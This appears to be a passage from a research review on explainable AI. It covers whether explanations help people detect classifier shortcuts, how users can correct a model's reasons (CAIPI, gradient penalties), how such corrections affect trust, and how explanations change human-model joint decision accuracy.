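| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier, so the researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know about the shortcut. The median ratings suggest that the methods didn't fail completely. Without a warning, people who saw highlights or concept scores rated the faulty classifier a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. A rating of 3 means people were unsure. That could be enough if their doubts lead someone to test the model, but otherwise it won't keep the model out of a hospital.

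*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the paper's conclusion, with a subtitle stating that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that, for text, different methods often explain the same input differently and their success varies with the type of shortcut. A single conclusion about all explanations is therefore unlikely to hold.

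Two recent user studies leave open whether people would notice a fault they don't expect. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a version of the husky-and-wolf task with 84 people recruited online. They studied five examples, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures. Predicting outputs is a stricter test of understanding than naming snow, but participants weren't asked whether anything was wrong. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students spent six sessions marking which of a model's concepts were spurious. They knew they were looking for faults, and the study focused more on the debugging method than on the people using it.

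### Explanations that excuse a mistake

An explanation can also make a mistake look better. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed people handwritten digits along with a neural network's labels. One group also saw the three training images that the network treated as most similar to each digit, with their labels. If the network had labeled a 6 as a 0, for example, these might be three zeros that looked like sixes. The other group saw three unrelated digits, so that both groups had the same amount to look at.

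People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each label was correct. In the first experiment, with 165 people, wrong labels averaged 1.82 with similar examples and 1.62 without them (p < .05). Right labels averaged 4.73 and 4.67, not a significant difference. In the second experiment, with 184 people, wrong labels averaged 1.40 with similar examples and 1.24 without them, and the examples again made no significant difference to ratings of right labels.

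The effect is small, and most people disagreed with the wrong labels whether or not they saw the examples. Ford and colleagues suggest the examples show the network working consistently from misleading data. That is true and useful to someone repairing the model, who might look for more zeros shaped like sixes. But the examples might make someone who only has to approve or reject labels slightly more likely to let a mistake through. The examples had no significant effect on people's scores on a trust questionnaire, though those scores fell when the network made more mistakes.

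Professionals misread explanations too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists use two popular tools. One is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the whole model from its curves. The other, SHAP, divides a model's output among its features. The researchers interviewed six people about problems in their daily work, then watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists tended to trust them too much and misunderstood what the tools were for.

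Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason people miss a model's faults, because the curves of an additive model are the model itself. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that Adebayo and colleagues cite, people found it hard to debug a simple model of house prices even when they could see the weight it gave each feature.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's fault even from experts in the subject, in this case law and criminal justice.

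### When a strange explanation is a useful alarm

A strange explanation is most useful when the model's shortcut is something the explanation can show, such as a patch of snow or a word. The reader also has to know the subject well enough to see that the feature is irrelevant. Anyone can see that a source tag isn't evidence of a horse, but a person who has never read a tribunal judgment might think "respondents failed to" is a good reason to predict that the claimant won. The explainer also has to be faithful to the model. If it marks a hospital tag for sound and faulty models alike, developers will waste time on false alarms and may start ignoring the explanations.

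The reader must also see a case that contains the shortcut. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, someone who looks at ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If one in 50 has a tag, the chance is 18%.

For the same reason, a plausible explanation doesn't clear a model. In the earlier Bayesian example, a single reasonable explanation cut the chance of a shortcut from 10% to about 1%. But the example assumed that a model with a shortcut gives an unreasonable explanation 90% of the time. Suppose that it does so only on the fifth of pictures that contain the tag. On the rest, it gives unreasonable explanations 20% of the time, just like a sound model. Overall, it gives an unreasonable explanation with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and a reasonable one with probability 0.66. After one reasonable explanation, the chance of a shortcut is:

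P(shortcut | reasonable) = (0.66 × 0.1) / (0.66 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.066 / 0.786 ≈ 8.4%

That is hardly lower than the 10% the user started with. The network with the aeroplane shortcut would have passed such a check because its highlights for horses looked right. Sorting the explanations for the whole dataset is a better check, and testing the model on data from elsewhere may expose a shortcut that highlights can't show.

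## Can users correct a model's reasons, and does trust recover?

Someone who finds that a classifier recognises dogs by their leads may want to fix it. More labelled photographs won't do that if most of the dogs in them also wear leads. The labels were already right, so the user needs a way to correct the model's reasons.

In what Teso and Kersting call explanatory interactive learning, the user sees the model's explanations during training and corrects them as well as its labels. These methods can remove a shortcut the model has learned, at least when the user knows what the shortcut is. There is much less evidence about whether people then trust the model again.

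### A loop of questions and corrections

Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, extends active learning, in which a model picks unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. (It explains its predictions with LIME, and the name is short for caipirinhas, which contain limes.) CAIPI starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeats six steps:

1. Select a case from the pool, usually one that the model is unsure about.
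2. Predict its label.
3. Explain the prediction by listing the features that contributed most, such as words or patches of an image.
4. Show all this to the user and take her correction.
5. Turn the correction into new training examples, called counterexamples.
6. Retrain the model on the enlarged training set.

The loop stops when the model is good enough or the user has answered as many questions as planned. What she does in step 4 depends on the case:

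- **Right for the right reasons.** She has nothing to correct.
- **Wrong.** She gives the correct label. CAIPI assumes that the explanation is wrong too, and doesn't ask her to correct it.
- **Right for the wrong reasons.** She marks the features that the explanation treats as relevant but that she considers irrelevant.

Ordinary active learning can't handle the last case, because the user supplies only a label. CAIPI handles it by making several copies of the example for each feature she marked. Each copy keeps the label but has a different value for that feature. If she marks the lead in a photograph of a dog, the copies might have random colours where the lead was, and all of them are still labelled "dog". With three marked patches and five copies per patch, one correction produces 15 new training images.

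The new value can be random or come from another training example with the same label. The second option would work badly here, since most of the other dogs also wear leads.

### Why the counterexamples work

A classifier with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the first feature is muzzle length, from −1 (short) to 1 (long), and the second is 1 if the photograph shows a lead and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat".

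The training set has one dog with a long muzzle and a lead, (1, 1), and one cat with a short muzzle and no lead, (−1, −1). Many pairs of weights would separate them. A max-margin classifier picks the pair that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which means finding the smallest weights that give every dog a score of at least 1 and every cat a score of −1 or less. Here the two weights must add up to at least 1, and the smallest such pair is (0.5, 0.5). The classifier relies on the lead as much as on the muzzle because both features separate the two examples equally well.

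The user now marks the lead as irrelevant in both photographs. CAIPI adds a dog without a lead, (1, −1), and a cat with one, (−1, 1). The weights w₁ and w₂ must now satisfy two conditions:

w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

Adding them gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are (1, 0), and the lead drops out.

| | Weight on muzzle | Weight on lead | Score for a shelter dog with a fairly long muzzle and no lead, (0.8, −1) |
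|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1, so "cat" |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8, so "dog" |

Teso and Kersting give a more general version of this argument. The original dog and its counterexample differ only in the lead, and both lie exactly on the edge of the gap, with a score of 1. The lead therefore can't contribute to the score. This holds only approximately when there are many features and a few random copies.

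The model also has to be able to express the rule the user has in mind. Teso and Kersting tested this on 5×5-pixel images that fitted two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, so the labels alone could not show which rule was intended. They gave corrections that favoured one rule or the other. A max-margin classifier that spreads its weight over many features hardly responded, but a version that tends to use few features moved clearly towards the intended rule.

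### Penalising the wrong reasons

An earlier method leaves the training examples alone and changes what the model tries to achieve. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Their loss has three parts:

loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × weight size

The **right answers** term is Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ. For each example n, ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to label k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The lower the probability the model gives to an example's correct label, the more that example adds to the sum. Most classifiers already train on this term.

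The **right reasons** term is Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)². Aₙⱼ is 1 if the user has marked feature j of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in that feature would change the sum of the model's log probabilities. If the output is sensitive to a marked feature, the loss goes up.

**Weight size** is Σᵢ θᵢ², the sum of the model's squared weights. This is also standard, and it discourages needlessly complicated models.

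Both classifiers in the table give the dog with a lead a score of 1, which a standard logistic curve turns into a probability of 73%, so they do equally well on right answers. The bad classifier has slightly smaller weights, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0², so without the new middle term, training would slightly favour using the lead. If the user has marked the lead, the middle term is about 0.053 for the bad classifier and zero for the good one. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 0.0001, so the bad classifier's penalty is about 53, which is much larger than its advantage in weight size.

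They penalised irrelevant features rather than rewarding relevant ones because the derivative for a relevant feature should be small when the model is already sure of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since people's marks may be imprecise. Unmarked examples add nothing to the middle term.

The method needs a model whose derivatives can be computed, such as a neural network. CAIPI's counterexamples work with any model.

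### Decoys, horses and sugar beet

Schramowski and colleagues tried both methods in 2020, starting with 70,000 small pictures of ten types of clothing. They put a 4×4-pixel patch in a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade identified the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures.

| Correction | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
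|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| One counterexample per picture | 93% | 82% |
| Three per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Five per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Penalty on wrong reasons | 89% | 85% |

One counterexample per picture was enough to undo most of the damage. But the user was simulated by a program that knew where every patch was and never made a mistake, and the researchers added counterexamples for every training picture.

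They also penalised the horse classifier for using the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues had found. The highlights moved off the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. If the tags also helped with the test pictures, accuracy should fall once the model stops using them, so this score can't show whether the model got better at recognising horses.

The most realistic test involved Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. The researchers cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera. A neural network distinguished healthy discs from infected ones with 99% accuracy, which was suspiciously high because some infected leaves looked healthy to the human eye. For infected discs, the explanations highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had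 visible spots. The agar did reflect light differently under healthy and infected leaves, but that difference wouldn't help diagnose a plant in a field.

A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned her decision into a mask for each image and retrained the network with the penalty. After that, the explanations highlighted the leaf and often the spots.

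They had no images without the shortcut to test it on, so they made some by painting over the background with an average colour.

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

These figures give equal weight to healthy and infected leaves, so 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network scored four points lower than the uncorrected one on the original images, where the agar was a reliable clue, and much better without that clue. Painted backgrounds are a rather artificial test, though, because the training images had none.

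The researchers couldn't fully correct a second network, trained on ordinary colour images. Its accuracy went from 89% to 87%, and it kept using the background whatever settings they tried. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the range of the colour images, so those images may not have contained enough other useful information. Correction can discourage a model from using a bad reason, but the model can only switch to a better one if the data contain it.

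### How many corrections does it take?

If a shortcut is known and simple, correcting it may take far fewer than thousands of marked explanations. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares six correction methods on images with decoys. The penalty method of Ross and colleagues needed only a few dozen marked images, while counterexamples needed considerably more. On handwritten digits, the decoys had cut accuracy from 98.8% to 78.9%, and with all images marked, the six methods raised it to between 96.6% and 99.1%. Most of them also worked on a model that had already learned the shortcut, so a developer may not have to start again.

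Ross and colleagues had found something similar with their own small colour images. Switching the network from one rule to another took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. The plant physiologist had to make only one decision, because "ignore the background" applied to every image.

These counts leave out the work of finding the shortcut. Active learning can make that harder because it tends to select cases the model is unsure about, and a model that uses a shortcut may be very sure when the shortcut is present. A loop that shows the user only doubtful cases could run for a long time without including a dog on a lead. Schramowski and colleagues treat how many interactions are needed, and how best to choose them, as open problems.

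Another reply to the cost objection is to skip the corrections. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that if developers know about a spurious correlation, it is simpler and more effective to remove it from the data before training. That is good advice for a source tag, which anyone can crop or paint over, but it is harder to follow when the misleading feature overlaps with the object, as a lead does with a dog's neck.

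### When the user is wrong

Users can also be wrong about what a good reason is. The 2022 comparison tested careless feedback by giving each method marks that were correct, incomplete or arbitrary. For four of the methods, the table shows how many percentage points each kind of feedback added to accuracy on the digits with decoys.

| Method | Correct marks | Incomplete marks | Arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|---|
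| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |
| Right for the Better Reasons | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |

Ideally, arbitrary marks would change nothing. The first two methods come close to this, although counterexamples do poorly with incomplete marks because part of the decoy remains in the new images. Right for the Better Reasons fails badly when the marks are arbitrary. The last method improves the model by almost the same amount whatever the user marks, so the improvement can't come from the user's knowledge.

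Arbitrary marks, however, do not closely resemble the mistakes of a sincere expert. An expert who is wrong will keep marking the same valid signal as irrelevant, as the chess grandmasters might have done with AlphaZero's odd queen moves. None of the tests in the comparison covers this kind of consistent error.

The sugar-beet study suggests limiting the damage by forbidding only what one knows to be irrelevant. The physiologist ruled out the agar but did not tell the network what to look for on the leaf. After the correction, it could still classify infected leaves that had no visible symptoms, using signals she couldn't see. If she had insisted on visible spots, the network might have lost those signals.

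Some researchers would rather teach a model the right reasons. *Machine Learning from Explanations* argues that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily produce right ones, and that giving the right reason is much easier than listing every possible mistake. But the 2022 comparison states that a wrong reason is often easier to name than a right one. Both can be true, because a user can easily name one wrong reason without being able to list them all.

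Some of the skin lesion pictures in the comparison had a coloured patch next to the lesion. When the researchers penalised the model for relying on the patch, an explanation of the revised model highlighted the picture's dark corners, a second possible shortcut they hadn't known about. That discovery is useful if someone notices it and corrects the model again. Rewarding the model for using the right region gave better-looking highlights on these pictures, but it can't guarantee that the model ignores the patch. On the clothing pictures with decoys, accuracy with the reward method was 58.2%, the same as without any correction.

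For users who aren't sure what the right reason is, Ross and colleagues propose training several models. The first trains normally, and each later model trains with a penalty on whatever the earlier ones used, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then compares the models and chooses one, so she has to recognise a good reason but doesn't have to think of it herself. On the small colour images, the first two models found the two valid rules and the third did no better than guessing.

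### When only the highlights improve

Training on explanations can also improve the explanations while the model keeps using the shortcut. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should change that behaviour. If the explanations aren't faithful, training may only make them look better.

Even the derivative used in their penalty allows this. It measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, but a lead is either in the photograph or not. A network could learn a response that is flat near both "lead" and "no lead", with a steep step in between. The derivative and the penalty would then be zero for every training photograph, yet removing the lead would still change the output from "dog" to "cat".

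The 2022 comparison measured how strongly the highlights fell on the known shortcut. For skin lesions, the shortcut was a coloured patch, and one method trained the model so that highlights from an explainer called Grad-CAM stayed off it. Grad-CAM's score for the patch fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. LIME, another explainer, was not used in the training, and its score fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%, and none of the six methods improved it. The comparison still counts the better explanations as a success. A more cautious reading is that the training partly changed what Grad-CAM highlighted without changing how much the model relied on the patch.

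The choice of explainer can also make a repaired model look faulty. On the digits with decoys, the penalty of Ross and colleagues fully restored accuracy and reduced the decoy's score to zero with the explainer used in training. The decoy's score was still 32.1% with LIME, so a user who checked the repair that way might have concluded that it had failed.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in images and compared methods that constrain a model's explanations with methods that, like CAIPI, use people's marks to alter the training data. Constraining the explanations brought them closer to what people had marked, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Altering the data raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the models rely more on the object itself. This worked best when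 the shortcut could be separated from the object.

Counterexamples have an advantage here because they change what the model has to get right. A network with the step-shaped response would misclassify a dog without a lead, and training would push it to change. Whichever method developers use, they should check the repair by removing the lead or testing on new data, not with the explainer they trained on.

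### What correcting a model does to trust

The questionnaire study by Schramowski and colleagues can't show whether helping to fix a model makes users trust it more, as one might expect. Its participants didn't correct anything, and those who saw wrong explanations never saw them corrected.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked people to correct a model in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector, which drew boxes around faces and made 18 mistakes. In half of the conditions, the researchers asked participants to fix the boxes and told them that the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 images. A 45-second pause between rounds made this claim more believable. In the other conditions, participants only said whether each result was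 correct.

The system followed a script and ignored the corrections. Over the three rounds, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to learn from them, but those who fixed the boxes trusted it less and thought it less accurate. There was no sign that this depended on whether the system improved. People whose system improved noticed the change but didn't trust the system more. They rated the change more positively than people whose system stayed the same and, if they had fixed boxes, were more inclined to believe that the system was using their corrections.

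Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing a mistake makes it easier to remember. Someone who spends ten seconds redrawing a box and one second approving a good one may overestimate how often the system fails. The effect was fairly small, with feedback accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The participants also corrected answers rather than reasons, since moving a box to the right face is more like changing "cat" to "dog" than like telling a model to ignore the lead.

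The same researchers came closer to that in three further experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The first returned to the face detector to separate the effect of fixing boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning. The belief made no significant difference. Compared with people who only judged the system's results, people who fixed boxes thought it had changed for the worse, but the drop in trust was no longer significant. The paper's abstract still reports lower trust. The experiment had 107 participants, some carried over from the 2020 experiment, so it is neither an independent replication nor a convincing failure to replicate.

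The other two experiments involved explanations. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and highlighted the five words that had counted most. The researchers had sabotaged it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted towards history. One group gave the system no feedback, another corrected its labels and rated the highlighted words, and a third also replaced the words with better ones. The last two groups believed the system was learning from them.

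| Participants | Effect of the type of feedback on trust | Effect on perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 144 crowdworkers | Not significant (p = .43) | Not significant (p = .39) |
| 94 computer science students | Not significant (p = .23) | Not significant (p = .42) |

Correcting the reasons did not detectably lower trust, but it didn't raise it either, whereas fixing the boxes in 2020 had lowered it. In every group, people thought the classifier became more accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that trust did not fall because choosing the best words is partly a matter of opinion, so people feel they are shaping the system rather than correcting its mistakes. That may be so, but the experiments also differed in the task and in whether people saw explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity on its own.

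It matters more for recovery that the classifier never changed. A participant who crossed out "hardware" in the first round could see it counted towards history again in the third. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human teams which found that people trust a leader less when the leader asks for their views and ignores them. A system that did drop "hardware" might have earned more trust. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. Control may therefore affect what people do with a model even where it doesn't change their questionnaire answers.

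To find out whether trust recovers, researchers would need to let people correct a model's reasons, retrain it on those corrections and measure trust before and after. A second group should watch the same improvement without making corrections, to separate the effect of the repair from the effect of taking part. A third should see a model whose highlights improve although it still relies on the shortcut. If that group's trust recovered just as well, people would be responding to the better highlights and not to the repair.

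## How do unreasonable explanations affect decisions made jointly with a model?

When a doctor or a content moderator works with a model and makes the final decision, the most important measure is how many of the final decisions are right. That number can be high even if the person distrusts the model, or low even if they like it. An unreasonable explanation can raise or lower it, depending on which of the model's answers the explanation leads the person to overrule.

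### When it pays to overrule the model

In an invented case, a clerk at an animal shelter has 100 small, blurry photographs to label. The model gets 90 right, and she would get 75 right by herself. The model's explanation looks wrong to her for 20 photographs, so she labels those herself and accepts the model's labels for the other 80.

| | Model right on the 20 odd cases | Model right on the other 80 | Clerk right on the 20 odd cases | Score of clerk and model together |
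|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddity is unrelated to error | 18 | 72 | 15 | 72 + 15 = 87 |
| Oddity tracks error | 12 | 78 | 15 | 78 + 15 = 93 |

In the first row she would have done better to accept everything. In the second, she and the model together beat both the model and herself. The general formula is:

joint accuracy = model's accuracy + share overruled × (person's accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on those cases)

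For the first row this gives 90% + 20% × (75% − 90%) = 87%, and for the second 90% + 20% × (75% − 60%) = 93%. So rejecting odd-looking cases helps only when the model is less accurate on them than the person is.

This condition is hard to meet. Overruling the model leaves the total unchanged if the model gets 15 of the 20 odd cases right. The model would then be wrong on 25% of the odd cases and about 6% of the others, so its errors must be more than four times as common among the odd cases for overruling to help. The clerk must also stay accurate on those cases. If the odd photographs are the blurriest ones and the clerk gets only 11 of the 20 right, the total in the second row becomes 89, which is worse than the model alone.

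A model that relies on a shortcut can give odd explanations for correct answers. If every dog in the park wears a lead and the model relies on leads, the highlights will fall on the lead in exactly the photographs that the model labels correctly. If the clerk overrules those labels because the highlights look odd, she replaces correct answers with wrong ones.

A person deciding whether to overrule a model also has to know how good she is at the task. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) studies how reliance on AI suffers from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate their performance. These people may therefore be the most willing to overrule a model, even though they lose the most by doing so.

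### Explanations taken from another question

An experiment on cooking videos nearly matches the first row of the table. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk to answer 20 yes-or-no questions such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" A real video recognition system supplied answers, and the researchers picked the questions so that 16 of its 20 answers were right. The system explained its answers by marking the relevant parts of the video under the progress bar and listing the actions, objects and places it had detected in them.

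Four groups of about 40 people took part. One saw the system's own explanations. Another saw explanations the system had produced for other questions, so they were unrelated to the answer on the screen. A third saw only the answers, and the last worked with no AI. The table compares the other three groups with the one that saw only the answers.

| Group | Errors | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|
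| The system's own explanations | Fewer (p < .05) | Higher (p < .01) |
| Explanations from other questions | More (p < .001) | Lower (p < .05) |
| No AI | No significant difference | Not applicable |

People who saw the swapped explanations also made more errors than people with no AI (p < .05), even though the AI was right 80% of the time.

The two columns together show that people must have rejected more of the system's right answers, because they agreed with it less often and made more errors. On a yes-or-no question, an error means either rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one, and accepting more wrong answers alone would have raised agreement. The swapped explanations were equally irrelevant whether the system was right or wrong, and the rule predicts that rejecting answers because of them will increase errors when the system is usually right.

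Nourani and colleagues think that people who saw swapped explanations lost trust in the system and quickly dismissed its answers. This fits the finding that they took less time than people who saw only the answers. But the explanations also directed people to parts of the video. Someone directed to a part where nobody touches an orange might quickly answer "no" without judging whether the system deserves trust. The good explanations may also have helped mainly by directing people to the right part of the video.

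The attitude measures fit this second reading slightly better. People who saw the swapped explanations found them less useful, but their estimates of the system's accuracy did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. In the cats-and-dogs study, by contrast, meaningless boxes lowered such estimates. Participants here learned the correct answer after each question about a video, so they could see that the system was usually right.

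### Correct advice with false reasons

An explanation can also be false about the subject. Suppose a model correctly labels a church Gothic and adds that Gothic buildings have round arches, when they typically have pointed ones. An architect would immediately find this unreasonable, but a beginner might not, because the explanation names a visible feature and comes with a correct label.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people with different levels of expertise to identify birds. Participants first answered without help, then saw the model's advice with an explanation that was sometimes incorrect. Some people got explanations in words and others got example pictures. According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

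Experts were not harmed more than non-experts, even though they are better at noticing a bad reason. This suggests that the harm did not come mainly from people noticing bad reasons and rejecting good advice. Experts may have noticed the bad reasons and relied on what they knew about birds. Non-experts had less knowledge to rely on, and the explanation may have changed what they thought they were seeing.

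*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment in which most participants, given a right answer with a flawed explanation, tried to reconcile the two rather than doubt the answer. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in the text. People were more likely to question the answer if the visual and written explanations contradicted each other. Someone who reconciles a right answer with a flawed explanation still makes the right decision, but may make worse decisions later if she had to accept something false to do it.

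In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Participants got no support, the AI's advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect ones. The researchers measured how well participants did with the AI and then without it, and examined how they understood the task.

People given incorrect explanations did worse while they had the AI's help, did worse alone afterwards, and learned flawed ways of telling architectural styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. A beginner who has learned that round arches are Gothic will keep scoring well as long as the model supplies the labels, but she will call a Romanesque church Gothic when she works alone.

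This also matters for joint decisions, because the person's own accuracy is part of the formula. If bad explanations lowered the shelter clerk's accuracy from 75% to 65%, she would correctly decide 13 instead of 15 of the 20 odd cases, where the model needs correcting, and the score in the better row would drop from 93 to 91. It is hard to say how large the effect is outside such experiments. The classification task needed no prior knowledge, and someone with years of experience probably wouldn't give up what she knows about arches because of one caption.

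### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Overruling the model would work best if its wrong answers came with strange explanations and its right answers with sensible ones. But many explanation methods produce support for the model's answer even when it is wrong. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes how a poor explanation may reveal that an answer is wrong, while one that looks credible enough may lead people to accept it. In that study, the explanations always supported the AI's answer, and people who trusted the AI more performed worse.

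Something similar seems to have happened to six radiologists in a study of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed them 36 nodules with a model's rating of how likely each was to be malignant. For a third of the cases, the radiologists saw only the rating. For another third, they also saw scores for features that radiologists use themselves, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its edge was. For the rest, they saw the scores and typical example images of each feature. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

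The radiologists did best with the fullest explanation when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse with the fullest explanation than with none. Their confidence in the model's right outputs was fairly high however much explanation they saw, while their confidence in its wrong outputs tended to rise with the amount of explanation. More explanation therefore tended to worsen calibration by narrowing the gap between the two.

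With six wrong outputs per version and six radiologists, each comparison rests on 36 judgements, and the paper describes tendencies instead of reporting significance tests. The radiologists also had only flat images and no patient histories, so they may have relied on the model more than they would at work. The balance of right and wrong cases was artificial too. At the model's reported accuracy of 93%, gaining one percentage point on the right outputs would make up for losing about 13 points on the wrong ones. The explanations could therefore raise the total number of correct diagnoses while making the model's errors harder to catch, and whether that is acceptable depends on which errors the radiologists miss.

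Larger experiments have asked whether explanations help a person and a model do better together than either would alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call this complementary performance. They went through earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations and found that the model alone would have done better in every case where they could compare. Three of their examples are:

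| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

The explanations in these studies brought people's accuracy closer to the model's, but not above it. When a person is 51% accurate and a model is 87% accurate, the person would do better by deciding alone in only a few cases.

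Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The pay rewarded accuracy, with an extra bonus on the review tasks for people who did better than the model. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence in that answer, and some also saw an explanation. For the beer reviews, the results were:

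| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| Person with the model's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the words that most supported the answer highlighted | 88% |

People working with the model did better on all three tasks than either did alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than showing the model's confidence (p = .24 for the beer reviews).

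The rule suggests why the model's confidence was useful. The researchers split the 50 beer reviews at the model's median confidence. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was more confident about and on 18 of the other 25. If people had accepted its answers on the first set and decided the second alone at their usual 82% accuracy, the formula predicts a score of 84% + 50% × (82% − 72%) = 89%, which matches their actual score. This is a rough check, because people probably found the doubtful reviews harder too, and nobody knows whether they worked this way. But it shows that a signal has to track the model's errors to be worth acting on, as the confidence score did in this experiment.

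The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Highlighted words in the beer reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions both raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The bar charts that kept people close to inaccurate scores for job applicants also seem to have encouraged people to accept the model's answer. With book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes and had learned to be careful.

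In a pilot study, highlights that made no intuitive sense confused some participants, so one of the researchers picked convincing passages by hand for the main experiment. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw these passages said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the hand-picked passages did not make people significantly more accurate than the automatic highlights did.

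Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) similarly found in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that an AI's prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but they found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved them further. People had some ability to tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change that ability.

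In one user study, explanations with a lot of incorrect information lowered people's performance when the AI was right, and correct explanations misled people into agreeing when the AI was wrong. Explanations helped when good ones came with right answers and bad ones came with wrong answers. Developers can't arrange this directly, because they would need to know which answers are wrong.

### Attempts to improve joint decisions

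The simplest remedy is to tell people how accurate the model is. This could stop the clerk from overruling a model that is better than she is, but she can't use a single figure for all photographs to decide which labels to doubt. If she responded by accepting every label, her score would rise from 87 to 90 when odd explanations are unrelated to errors, but fall from 93 to 90 when odd explanations tend to accompany wrong labels.

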